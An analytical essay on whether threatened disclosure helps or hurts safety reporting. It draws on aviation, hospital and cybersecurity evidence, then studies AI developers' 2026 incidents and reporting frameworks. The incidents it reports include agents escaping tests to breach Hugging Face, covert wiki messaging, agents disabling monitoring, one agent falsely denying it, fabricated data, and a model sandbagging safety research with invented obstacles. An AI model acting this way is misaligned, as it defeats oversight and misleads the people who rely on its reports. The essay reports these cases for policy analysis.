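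The story may still work as a tacit threat to disclose information that remains secret. Executives at both companies now know that a fairly large group is willing to talk, which should make them think future leaks are more likely. They could respond by delaying a dangerous model or telling fewer employees about it.

Politicians reacted quickly. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who had led the October letter, as saying the public deserved to hear directly from the employees. Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to delay action until the next year.

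On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying the initial training of a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. He also asked Congress to let the government halt dangerous development, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. An Anthropic spokesperson had already mentioned training delays in the company's reply to Mills, so the delay may not have been a response to the Axios story, which appeared six days before Amodei's announcement. If this was the same delay, Anthropic had decided on it before the story appeared, though perhaps after a reporter called. Only Anthropic's internal records could show whether the prospect of publicity influenced its decision. The same uncertainty applies to Meta's removal of its chatbot rules after Reuters sent questions.

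## Whether fear of exposure suppresses or distorts reporting

A company that fears leaks can tell fewer people about a problem, or make sure that nobody writes it down. Critics of threatened disclosure can build an objection on this:

1. Organizations prevent accidents by having staff record errors and near misses.
2. Staff and managers record less when someone may publish the records.
3. Threats of exposure therefore reduce the information on which safety depends.

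Even if fear of exposure suppresses or distorts reporting, threats might still improve safety by making managers act on more of what they learn. Suppose a plant has 100 near misses a year. Staff record 60, and managers fix the causes of one in five, which is 12. If fear of exposure cuts the records to 40 but makes managers fix half of them, they fix 20. If it cuts the records to 20 and managers still fix half, they fix only 10, fewer than before. The effect on safety therefore depends on how much recording falls, and on whether staff stop recording the most serious events first.

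### Records that prevent accidents

The claim that safety depends on records of near misses has good support. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1% did major harm, so a hospital that learned only from injuries would miss most of its warnings.

But a record is of little use if it stays inside one organization. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew descended too early on the way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountain. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, news of the incident stayed within the company. In December the crew of TWA Flight 514 made a similar mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

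### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which collects voluntary reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975 and had NASA take over the reports the next year, because it recognized that people would not trust a system run by the agency that punishes them, as the pilots' association AOPA explains in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. The FAA still helps to pay for ASRS, but NASA funds the director's post to keep the system independent (NASA, 2016).

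The form for NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has a strip at the top with the reporter's name and address. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, and one may call the reporter with questions. NASA then returns the strip as proof of submission, removes identifying details from the record and destroys the original. After more than 1.4 million reports, NASA said that ASRS had never revealed a reporter's identity.

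Reporters also get some immunity. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence if

- she broke the rule by accident
- the event did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years
- she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she should have known about it

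Reports grew from about 400 a month in the early years to 8,841 a month in 2023, so many people will describe their own mistakes on these terms. This doesn't prove that confidentiality is the reason, because a pilot who has broken a rule also has a selfish reason to report it.

The number of reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) doesn't measure safety. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, so the drop isn't evidence that pilots had become more careful or more secretive. Nobody knows what share of events pilots report, which is why NASA once surveyed a random sample of pilots. Staff can also receive more reports than they can handle. ASRS's director once told InvestigateWest that analysts read every report but fully processed only 20%.

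NASA runs a similar system for railways, and only 23 of about 800 US railway companies have taken part. Some withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. Confidentiality alone therefore doesn't make a reporting system work. Wei and Heim credit the success of ASRS partly to the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in the design. They doubt that the model would suit AI developers, who compete hard and are reluctant to share technical information.

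NASA (2021) says that ASRS removes the names of companies as well as those of the people who report. The success of ASRS therefore can't show whether pilots would report as freely if the public could see which airline they worked for.

### Privilege for hospital reports

In the US, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects hospitals differently. A hospital can send incident reports and its analysis of them to a registered patient safety organization. The documents are then privileged, so a patient who sues generally can't obtain them. The patient can still get her medical records, and the hospital can't make an existing record secret by sending the organization a copy.

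ASRS mainly protects pilots from the regulator, while this privilege also lets a hospital withhold its analysis from patients. The act separately forbids hospitals to punish staff for reporting in good faith, so Congress could let patients see more of the analysis and still keep that protection.

Doctors say the privilege matters. In a 2005 survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to submit incident reports if the law protected the reports from discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents. But these are predictions, and doctors could say yes without having to report anything. A better test could be to compare how much hospital staff recorded before and after 2004, in Florida and in neighbouring states. Florida's voters gave patients a right to see records of adverse medical incidents that year, and in 2017 the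 state's supreme court held that the federal privilege did not cover reports that Florida law required.

### Surgeons who avoided sicker patients

Publicity can distort the work itself as well as the records. In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, the year Pennsylvania began publishing both. The states adjusted these "report cards" for how ill the patients were, but surgeons may notice risks that the adjustment misses, so they can improve their scores by turning away the riskiest patients.

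Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) tested for this in *Is More Information Better?*, using records from 1987 to 1994 of elderly patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states, and measured how ill patients were by what hospitals had spent on them in the previous year. They also looked at heart attack patients, whom hospitals can't easily turn away.

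| Change in average spending in the year before treatment, 1990 to 1994 | New York and Pennsylvania | All other states |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack patients | +8.5% | +9.4% |
| Bypass patients | −7.0% | +0.1% |

The health of heart attack patients changed by similar amounts in states with and without report cards, so the states' populations were not diverging in health. But bypass patients became healthier in the two states with report cards. After adjusting for other differences between hospitals, Dranove and colleagues estimated that illness among bypass patients in those two states fell by 4% to 5% relative to other states.

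Heart attack patients in these states became 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points more likely to have a bypass within a year, compared with an average of 13.1%. All of the extra operations went to healthier patients. Sicker patients, meaning those who had been in hospital the year before, also received fewer angioplasties, the main alternative to a bypass. Their readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, a large increase given the average of around 9% for all heart attack patients. Their death rate rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis, but the increase was not statistically significant in the other.

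The report cards would not have revealed this harm. Among patients who had a bypass, deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point, and earlier studies had treated such falls as a success. A surgeon who operates on 80 patients with a 2% risk of death and 20 with a 10% risk will lose 3.6% of his patients on average. If he turns away half of the sicker group, his death rate drops to 2.9% even though his surgery has not improved.

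In a 1996 survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of surgeons said that they accepted only healthier candidates for bypasses because of the report cards.

The study's main weakness is that only two states had these report cards, so other changes in heart care there could have affected the results. The harm to sicker patients still appeared when Dranove and colleagues compared the two states only with Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey. They caution that they measured only the first few years. Sicker heart attack patients moved towards teaching hospitals, which could be a benefit, and weak surgeons might eventually improve or stop operating. They suggest publishing results for everyone with an illness, instead of everyone who has an operation, because hospitals would then gain less by refusing to operate.

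The surgeons faced mandatory disclosure rather than a threat, and their case isn't evidence that people hide errors, since surgeons can't easily leave a death out of the records. But a threat could have a similar effect if the person making it demanded a better score. For example, a chemical company told to reduce its rate of failed tests could stop testing its oldest valves. If it were told to replace those valves, it would have to buy new ones.

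### What lawyers keep out of writing

The most direct evidence that fear of exposure reduces what people write comes from cybersecurity, where companies fear lawsuits. In 2019 the personal data of 100 million customers was stolen from Capital One, a US bank. A federal court later ordered the bank to give its investigators' report on the theft to customers who were suing it, according to Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022).

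*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others who deal with cybersecurity breaches. None of the 23 lawyers interviewed always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One lawyer estimated that investigators wrote reports in 75% of cases before the Capital One ruling and at most 25% afterwards. An investigator said lawyers asked for a formal report in less than 5% of cases, because such a report would have to "document all the screw ups."

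Several lawyers were more willing to ask for a written report on a breach when the company's defences had been good, so the worst failures are the least likely to be documented. Investigators said the lack of reports made it harder for companies to learn from breaches. Without written recommendations, technical staff struggle to persuade senior managers to pay for improvements, and the advice can be lost when the person who heard it leaves.

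Courts also rarely protect routine security assessments done before a breach, but most interviewees thought companies carried them out anyway because the benefits outweighed the legal risk. Some lawyers did tone down the wording. Fear of exposure thus seems to suppress writing mostly after something has gone wrong, when a lawsuit is more likely and a report would explain who was at fault.

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common these practices are or what causes them. They also suspect that some law firms exaggerate the need for secrecy because it brings them business. The lawyers were deciding what outside investigators should write, which is different from a nurse or an engineer deciding whether to record her own mistake. There is little evidence about employees' own decisions, and it consists largely of surveys like the one of physicians. Even less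 evidence separates the fear of newspaper coverage from the fear of lawsuits.

Exposure can also reduce harm even when it suppresses some reporting. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. The complaints came from consumers, so companies couldn't lower the number by recording less.

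### Separating the reporter from the organization

One reply to the objection is to keep the reporter's identity confidential but publish what the organization did. ASRS already does this on a small scale. When a report describes a hazard, NASA can send an alert, without the reporter's name, to whoever can fix it. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said in a reply published by NASA that it would enlarge a painted X on some closed pavement and move it closer to the runway edge, so that pilots would not mistake the area for a taxiway. However, the repair was cheap, and the airport had little to be ashamed of.

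Schwarcz and colleagues make a more ambitious proposal for data breaches. Courts would not let anyone use a company's work on a breach against it, but the company would have to publish a standard set of facts about what happened.

The chemical plant shows how this could work for a near miss. One night the sticking valve jams, and a backup releases the pressure. The operator on duty had silenced an alarm because it had given false warnings all week. He reports this to an outside body modelled on ASRS, which checks the facts with the company and divides the report in two.

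| Published | Kept secret |
|---|---|
| The company, the plant and the type of valve | The operator's name and job title |
| The quarter in which the valve jammed | The date and the shift |
| That someone silenced an alarm after a week of false warnings | Who silenced it, and his own account of why |
| That the valve had failed a test in March | Who ran the test |
| The promised repair, its deadline and whether the company met it | Notes of interviews with other staff |

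The public would learn that the company had known about the valve since March, but not whether the same operator had silenced alarms before. A worker hurt in a later accident could not use the report to find out either. As with ASRS, the protection should not cover crimes or deliberate violations.

Keeping reporters anonymous would be harder in a chemical plant than in aviation. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) can hide a pilot among many thousands, but if only four people work nights at a plant, their manager can probably guess who sent a report. An outside body that receives the reports could wait a few months before disclosing them or combine reports from several plants, but either would take some pressure off the company. Workers who report would still need a law against retaliation.

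The reply is also less reassuring for managers than for staff. The failed test in March embarrasses whoever ignored it, and that person can avoid a repeat by ordering fewer tests or asking for the results by telephone. Companies take advantage of gaps in reporting rules. Kesari found that where states exempted encrypted data, companies did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the key. A legal duty to record test results would help, as would letting staff report directly to the outside body so that a manager can't block a report.

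An engineer who threatens disclosure can make the same separation by threatening to publish the March test and the company's failure to act on it, but nothing that identifies the operators. Her colleagues would then have less reason to stop recording their mistakes. If the company gives in privately, though, most of them will never hear about the threat. The managers who decide what the company tests next will still know that a written test result gave her leverage.

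## How AI developers' incidents became public in 2026

An AI developer keeps most records of how its models behave in testing on its own computers, just as the chemical plant keeps its valve tests in its own files. But AI agents, models that carry out long tasks using software tools, can reach other people's computers, and an outsider may then have evidence too. This happened to several frontier AI developers in 2026. Their incidents allow a rough comparison between cases an outsider could report and cases only the developer knew about.

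### The breach at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. According to OpenAI, the models were running with reduced safeguards when they got onto the internet and into other organizations' systems. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack on Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models, to 11–13 July.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and said so publicly on 21 July, a date confirmed by the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The public learned of the break-in three days after it ended and of OpenAI's part in it eight days after it ended.

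Two accounts agree that Hugging Face knew of the attack before OpenAI did, but they differ slightly on what alerted OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI claims to have learned of the attack when Hugging Face told it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, says OpenAI realized only after Hugging Face had gone public and reported the attack to law enforcement.

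Hugging Face made no known demand of OpenAI, and could hardly have made one before OpenAI recognized the agents as its own. The disclosure was carried out rather than threatened, but it may still have put OpenAI under tacit pressure on 20 July, because Hugging Face had evidence of the attack and the police had a report. If OpenAI had said nothing, it would have risked a second scandal when somebody traced the agents. The bargaining models predict a quick admission under such pressure, but a company that felt it owed its victim an explanation would also have admitted it quickly.

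Earlier signs had been visible only to OpenAI. Not For Private Gain says that OpenAI's agents had been communicating on an internal message board since 12 May, 60 days before the attack began. The state alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped their test environment. An outsider with OpenAI's records might have been able to press for better monitoring before anyone was hurt.

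### The German wiki

That spring, OpenAI's agents had also been leaving messages for each other on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers that hardly anyone still used. They did this for roughly two months, according to Fortune (2026). The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, found the messages in late August while searching the internet for signs of stray agents, and gave its report to Reuters. The group had counted more than 15,000 edits. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* puts the number of posts at roughly 18,000.

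Reuters published the story in early September and reported that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. In a later Reuters report, published by CNA as *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, the company said it had kept quiet because the wiki activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described publicly. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI's lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

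The distinction between a break-in and clutter on a public website is reasonable, but OpenAI drew it privately, so nobody outside the company could object until the collective came across the posts.

Anyone could have read the agents' posts online for months, but as far as anyone knows, nobody outside OpenAI recognized what they were until a week or two before the story came out.

By 10 September the researchers had added 10 more websites to their report. Volunteers who had joined the search on a chat server called Swarmchasers said they had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) cautions that most of these finds were only a handful of posts, that much of the material had not been independently confirmed, and that the volunteers usually couldn't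 tell whose agents had written it. OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

### Dates and delays

A dash in the table means that the accounts used for it give no date. All dates are in 2026 unless marked.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer learned | When it told those affected | When the public learned | Who else could have revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face already knew | 16 July, from Hugging Face; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face, police |
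| OpenAI's agents post on a German wiki | Spring | Weeks before September | – | Early September, from Reuters | Anyone who read the wiki |
| OpenAI's agents get into RubyGems, a software package repository | – | – | – | By mid-September, from third parties | RubyGems |
| OpenAI's agents probe US government websites | Summer | – | – | Late September, from OpenAI | The agencies |
| Anthropic's models breach three organizations | From April | – | – | 30 July, from Anthropic | The three organizations |
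| Meta's models get into another organization's systems | Months before disclosure | – | – | August, from Meta | That organization |
| Six earlier cases at OpenAI | October 2025 to August | – | – | 16 September, from OpenAI | Mostly employees only |
| OpenAI's agents switch off monitoring | 3 and 6 October | The same days | No outsider listed as affected | 20 October, from OpenAI | Employees only |

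The Anthropic dates come from an Anadolu Agency report of July 2026, which says the breaches happened during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. The table omits two other incidents because their dates are too uncertain to calculate a delay. One involved Australia's Medicare portal, and Google confirmed the other in September after a Wall Street Journal report.

The column on notifying those affected is nearly empty. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said in November that the company had notified affected organizations, but his statement gave no dates. The dates matter for safety because an organization that learns of an incident quickly can change its passwords and check for damage, even if the public hears much later.

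For some incidents only the month is known, so the delay is a range.

| Incident | Who made it public first | Days from event to publication |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The victim | 3 |
| German wiki | Outside researchers | Roughly 90 |
| Anthropic's earliest breach | The developer | 91–120 |
| OpenAI, October 2025 upload | The developer | 320–350 |
| OpenAI, January upload | The developer | 228–258 |
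| OpenAI, April file sharing | The developer | 139–168 |
| OpenAI, 3 October | The developer | 17 |
| OpenAI, 6 October | The developer | 14 |

Until September, incidents that only a developer had noticed stayed secret for three months to nearly a year. Hugging Face noticed its own breach and disclosed it within days. The wiki case falls in between because no outsider had spotted the posts. The Hugging Face and wiki incidents both became public within about two weeks of an outsider first recognizing them.

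This fits the idea that developers disclose faster when someone else could do it for them, but eight rows can't establish it, because the incidents differed in much more than who knew about them. Hugging Face suffered a serious attack and had customers to warn, whereas in the October 2025 upload, a model put a file on a public hosting service so that it could cite it. A company might publish the attack quickly and the upload slowly even if nobody outside could have found out about either.

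All the long delays began before the summer's revelations, and OpenAI's two shortest delays came after them. By October the company had faced the Hugging Face breach, the wiki story and questions from several states, and had adopted a new policy. Any of these could have shortened the delays.

The table's most serious limitation is that it includes only incidents that have become public. If a developer had ten incidents, published two of them after two weeks and never disclosed the other eight, the table would show an average delay of 14 days. California's attorney general says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but hasn't answered detailed questions about those incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). This count is an allegation in a lawsuit and may include events too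 small to deserve a report, but it is several times the number of OpenAI incidents in the table.

A better study would take every incident in several developers' logs, including unpublished ones, and compare similar incidents that did and did not leave traces outside the developer. Only the developers or someone with access to their logs could do it.

### OpenAI's reporting process

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with reports on six earlier cases. Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from what the developer or user intended. The framework covers released models and those OpenAI is still building or testing. Reportable behaviour includes acting without permission, trying to escape monitoring and working with other models without approval. According to Hürriyet Daily News, an incident doesn't have to cause harm or belong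 to a wider pattern to qualify, so near misses are included. California's SB 53 defines a critical safety incident much more narrowly.

Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, describe how a case is supposed to move through the process:

1. Any employee can flag a suspected case.
2. OpenAI's safety and alignment teams review it and decide whether it should become public.
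3. If it is ready to disclose, OpenAI aims to publish it within six business days.
4. If it needs a minor investigation, the target is 12 business days.
5. Complex cases, generally those that involve third parties, take longer.
6. An employee who thinks a case should be public, but is overruled, can take it to senior leadership.

Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that complex cases have no fixed timetable. OpenAI says it may issue a notice before it finishes investigating, but that security, legal and other obligations can delay the details.

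OpenAI put the Hugging Face breach in this last group, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The framework would therefore have set no deadline for disclosing the incident that did most to create demand for it. Leaving out a deadline can be reasonable, because a victim may need time to repair its systems before attackers read about the weaknesses. Project Zero faces the same problem with every software flaw but still sets a disclosure deadline.

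The six cases came from training or evaluation. In one, an unreleased model wrote instructions into its own summaries telling it to ignore its developer's messages, and OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. In another, a model that couldn't retrieve some earnings data made it up. Models also used an internal software store to exchange answers during training, when they were supposed to work separately. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates a further case to April, when agents told to use only local files put a workbook on the public internet to share it.

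OpenAI said the six cases were an initial set and did not show how often such cases happened or the full range of their severity. The caveat is sensible, but readers can't tell how OpenAI chose the six or how many cases employees flagged in total.

### Whether OpenAI has kept to its targets

The best test so far is a pair of incidents in October, when OpenAI agents working on internal code weakened the systems that monitor for misalignment. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026) reports that OpenAI detected each incident on the day it happened. On 3 October, an agent stopped alerts from reaching staff after misreading an instruction not to send messages. On 6 October, another agent removed monitoring from a program it was moving, then wrongly denied this when a user asked. OpenAI published its account of both incidents on 20 October.

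Counting from detection, 20 October was the 12th business day for the first incident and the 10th for the second (or the 11th and 9th if the company takes Columbus Day off). In both cases, OpenAI missed a six-business-day deadline but met a 12-business-day one. It would have kept to its policy if it had classed the incidents as needing a minor investigation. That classification seems fair, since Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, quotes the company as saying it still lacked a "satisfying explanation" for its agents' behaviour.

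OpenAI published the older incident on or just before the last permitted day. This looks like the clustering near deadlines seen elsewhere, although one date could easily be coincidence. OpenAI also chooses the track for each case, so it could make a late case on the six-day track count as on time by moving it to the 12-day track. To judge whether a case was on time, outsiders would need to know when OpenAI assigned it to a track as well as when OpenAI published it.

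A later report concerns Astra, OpenAI's most advanced released model, which sometimes did worse work when a task looked like safety research. It added needless steps, abandoned approaches that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist. The first sign of the problem was complaints from OpenAI's staff, which began in late August, according to Inc. Russia. OpenAI then built a test in which Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist when it thought the task was safety research and about 16% when it thought the task was ordinary development. thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes OpenAI's report as saying that its monitors did not flag most of these sessions.

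OpenAI left the case out of the September batch and published it afterwards, so publication took at least 16 days and probably much longer. The delay doesn't clearly break the policy, because the complaints came before the policy and designing a new test is more than a minor investigation. But it shows that a case on the last track can take an indefinite time to become public, even when it is important to safety and involves no third party.

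Mynavi News also reports that OpenAI had confirmed several earlier cases in which a deployment began with monitoring switched off. If employees flagged any of those cases after 16 September, the targets should have applied to them too. Mentioning them in a single sentence of another incident's report would not meet the targets in any useful sense.

OpenAI appears to have met its looser target in the two cases with usable dates. The company could settle most of the remaining doubt by publishing a tracker like Project Zero's that lists each flag's date, track and publication date, even when the details must be published later.

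### Why OpenAI changed its practice

The best-documented explanation for OpenAI's framework for sharing incidents is that an incident had already become public. OpenAI promised the framework when it confirmed the wiki activity, days after Reuters reported it, and the framework followed less than two weeks after the story. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, the company wrote that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents. OpenAI had known, or could have known, about the October 2025 upload for most of a year without creating such a process.

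OpenAI's own post ties the promise to the wiki incident, and Reuters reports that the company had earlier chosen to say nothing. Someone inside OpenAI may already have been drafting a policy, but the story probably affected the timing of the promise.

Fear of further exposure is a plausible motive for OpenAI's framework, but OpenAI hasn't given it as a reason. While OpenAI was writing the framework, volunteers were finding new sites every few days, and Fortune was already reporting several more that seemed to involve OpenAI's agents. CNA notes that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents, including the RubyGems intrusion, only after third parties had reported them. A company in this position would expect more such reports and might prefer to disclose some incidents itself.

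The choice of cases fits this explanation only partly. Volunteers might eventually have found the files that OpenAI's models uploaded to public services. But only OpenAI or someone who worked there could have revealed instructions inside a model's own summaries, or messages in an internal software store. Such a leak was a real possibility, since OpenAI was already looking for the source of one about Astra. But if OpenAI had mainly wanted to get ahead of the volunteers, a list of websites would have been a better thing to publish.

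The timetable fits even less well, because OpenAI set no deadline for incidents involving third parties, which outsiders are most likely to reveal. It promised the fastest reports for internal incidents, where others were least likely to publish first. This could mean that OpenAI wasn't thinking about exposure when it designed the process, or only that internal incidents are easier to write up.

No one is known to have threatened OpenAI with disclosure unless it created a reporting process. The collective had enough findings to make such a threat, but it took them to the press instead. If fear of exposure did influence OpenAI, the threat was tacit and came with little assurance that reform would prevent disclosure, because the volunteers would keep looking whatever the company did. OpenAI could only hope that people would judge it less harshly for incidents it had reported itself.

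Legal duties explain little about why these incidents became public. OpenAI has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires serious breaches and harms to be reported to authorities, not to the public. The Next Web points out that a wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit the code's categories. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also has a section on reporting critical safety incidents to outside bodies. Neither document required the company to publish a failed attempt to cite an uploaded file.

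The prospect of future law may have mattered more. Kai Chen, who leads OpenAI's alignment research, told Fried and Sabin that the company hoped its framework would help "inform shared standards and regulations." OpenAI was also working on ways to report incidents to the US government. If a company publishes the first workable process, regulators might adopt it, and pressure for rules was growing. Fortune reported that after the wiki story Alex Bores, a New York legislator, asked whether it proved the need for mandatory reporting. Baron's work on self-regulation suggests that companies sometimes reform to head off such pressure, but OpenAI has not said this was its aim.

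Investigators were involved by then. The Next Web reported that 15 states had demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence about the Hugging Face breach, and that California was reportedly investigating. California opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena later that month. On 16 November it sued OpenAI, asking a court to order changes in the company's practices. No court has yet tested its allegations.

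There is no evidence that investigators asked for a public reporting process, but OpenAI has since used the process in its defence, with Pusateri citing the framework and the company's published reports in response to the suit. The state said in its complaint that OpenAI had answered its subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts", other public material and redacted messages. If that is accurate, OpenAI was more willing to publish incidents it had chosen than to answer questions about the rest. It would also mean that a company can run a voluntary reporting process and still keep a good deal secret, and that the process may even make the secrecy easier to defend.

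OpenAI said its aim was to give people outside the company evidence about the risks of its models. Its actual motive is not on record, though parts of the framework support the stated aim. OpenAI published embarrassing cases that no outsider could have found, and its later report on Astra alarmed several critics of the industry. But informing outsiders was just as worthwhile in October 2025, when OpenAI published nothing about the upload. The stated aim helps explain how much the company now publishes, while the exposure of the wiki helps explain why it started in September.

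It is harder to judge whether any of this has improved safety practice. After the October incidents, OpenAI strengthened an automatic review so that it could stop an agent from disabling monitoring, and began building a system to shut down work that lacks the required monitoring. These changes are real, but OpenAI's own systems had caught both incidents, and the company had an obvious reason to repair its monitoring whether or not it meant to publish. The promise to publish within 12 business days may have sped up the repairs or only the report.

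The process also relies on employees to flag cases. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers a few weeks after launching it, and Koch (2026) treats the dismissals as evidence of the dangers of self-policing in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*. If employees now think that raising problems is risky, fewer cases will enter the process and its targets will become easier to meet.

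The Indian Express reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had also reported incidents months after they happened. Anthropic disclosed its three breaches nine days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, and that announcement may have led it to search its own records. Exposure would look like a less important reason for adopting a process as broad as OpenAI's if a developer with no exposed incidents also adopted one. It would look more important if only developers with exposed incidents did so, though they would probably also have the most incidents to report.

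### What companies tell investors

Publicly traded companies have another reason to disclose incidents, because securities law requires them to tell investors about matters important to the business. A 2026 study in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence* covered 307 AI incidents at 21 such companies. Securities filings specifically described four of them, or 1.3%.

The companies may have acted lawfully in not disclosing the other 303. An incident can injure someone, or come close to it, without much affecting the value of a very large company, and a general warning about the risks of AI may satisfy the rules. The duty is meant to protect investors, so it is a poor way to find out about near misses.

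The percentage also cannot be applied to the incidents in the table. OpenAI was still a private company when its agents broke into Hugging Face, so it had no such filings to make. The study included only incidents that somebody had found out about. It can show how seldom companies reported these known incidents to their investors, but an incident that a company kept entirely to itself would be missing from both the 307 and the filings.

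## Reporting rules and outside access at AI developers

Outsiders can't use an incident as leverage if the developer keeps it entirely to itself. To credibly threaten disclosure, a person must know that the incident happened, have evidence that the developer can't easily dismiss, and be free to publish it. Few people meet all three conditions. An employee who has seen the logs can lose her job for sharing them. A victim like Hugging Face can publish its own logs, but it knows only about attacks on itself. Users of a released model can publish what they saw it do, but they can't see the models that the company is still testing.

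Reporting laws and outside evaluators both let more people know about incidents. It is less certain that they let more people publish.

### What developers must report

*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, sets out the duties under California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code. Meta has not, so it must show another way that it complies with the EU's AI Act. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and mostly resembles SB 53.

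| | California (SB 53) | EU code of practice | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents covered | Death or injury from loss of control or from misuse of a model's weights; catastrophic harm; a model deceiving its developer to get around controls | Serious disruption of infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches; deaths; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | Similar to California |
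| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services (for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police) | European AI Office | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| What the public sees | Anonymous, combined figures once a year | No routine publication | Annual reports by the office |
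| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

(A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model.)

These laws cover some incidents inside a company, but few near misses. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and caused far less than the $1 billion of damage that California's SB 53 counts as catastrophic, so that law would have required a report only under its exception for models that deceive their developers. The EU's categories fit the attack better because they include serious breaches and serious harm to property.

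OpenAI's two monitoring failures in October are harder to classify. The agent that silenced alerts on 3 October had misread an instruction, which isn't deception. The agent that removed monitoring on 6 October then denied doing so, but California's rule would apply only if the denial was more than a mistake and pointed to a catastrophic risk. OpenAI published both cases under its voluntary process, though it may not have had to report either one to anyone.

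SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. A company could include near misses in a summary, but it can assess a risk as low without listing every event it considered. The office must restrict these summaries to staff who need to see them.

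### Learning from incidents and punishing them

Wei and Heim offer a way to compare such systems. They reviewed incident reporting in nine US industries, including nuclear power, pesticides and dams, and identified seven choices that the designer of a system for AI has to make:

- whether the aim is to learn from incidents or to hold someone accountable
- who sends reports and who receives them
- whether the system covers safety, security or violations of rights
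- how far a danger must have developed, from a hazard through a near miss to actual harm
- whether reporting is voluntary or compulsory
- who can know the reporter's identity
- what the recipient does next, such as sharing the information, publishing it, auditing the company or taking action against it

A company that expects a fine will be reluctant to report its mistakes voluntarily. A reporting system designed for accountability therefore usually has to make reports mandatory, while one designed for learning usually has to protect whoever sends them. Wei and Heim found few systems that pursued both aims, and they suggest that AI may need several systems, each with one aim.

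California has partly separated reporting from enforcement. Companies report to an emergency office, while the attorney general enforces the law. But this reassures companies less than reporting to NASA reassures pilots, because companies are required to report and a large developer can be liable for leaving something out. The office also accepts reports from the public, which could help catch incidents that a developer missed or hid.

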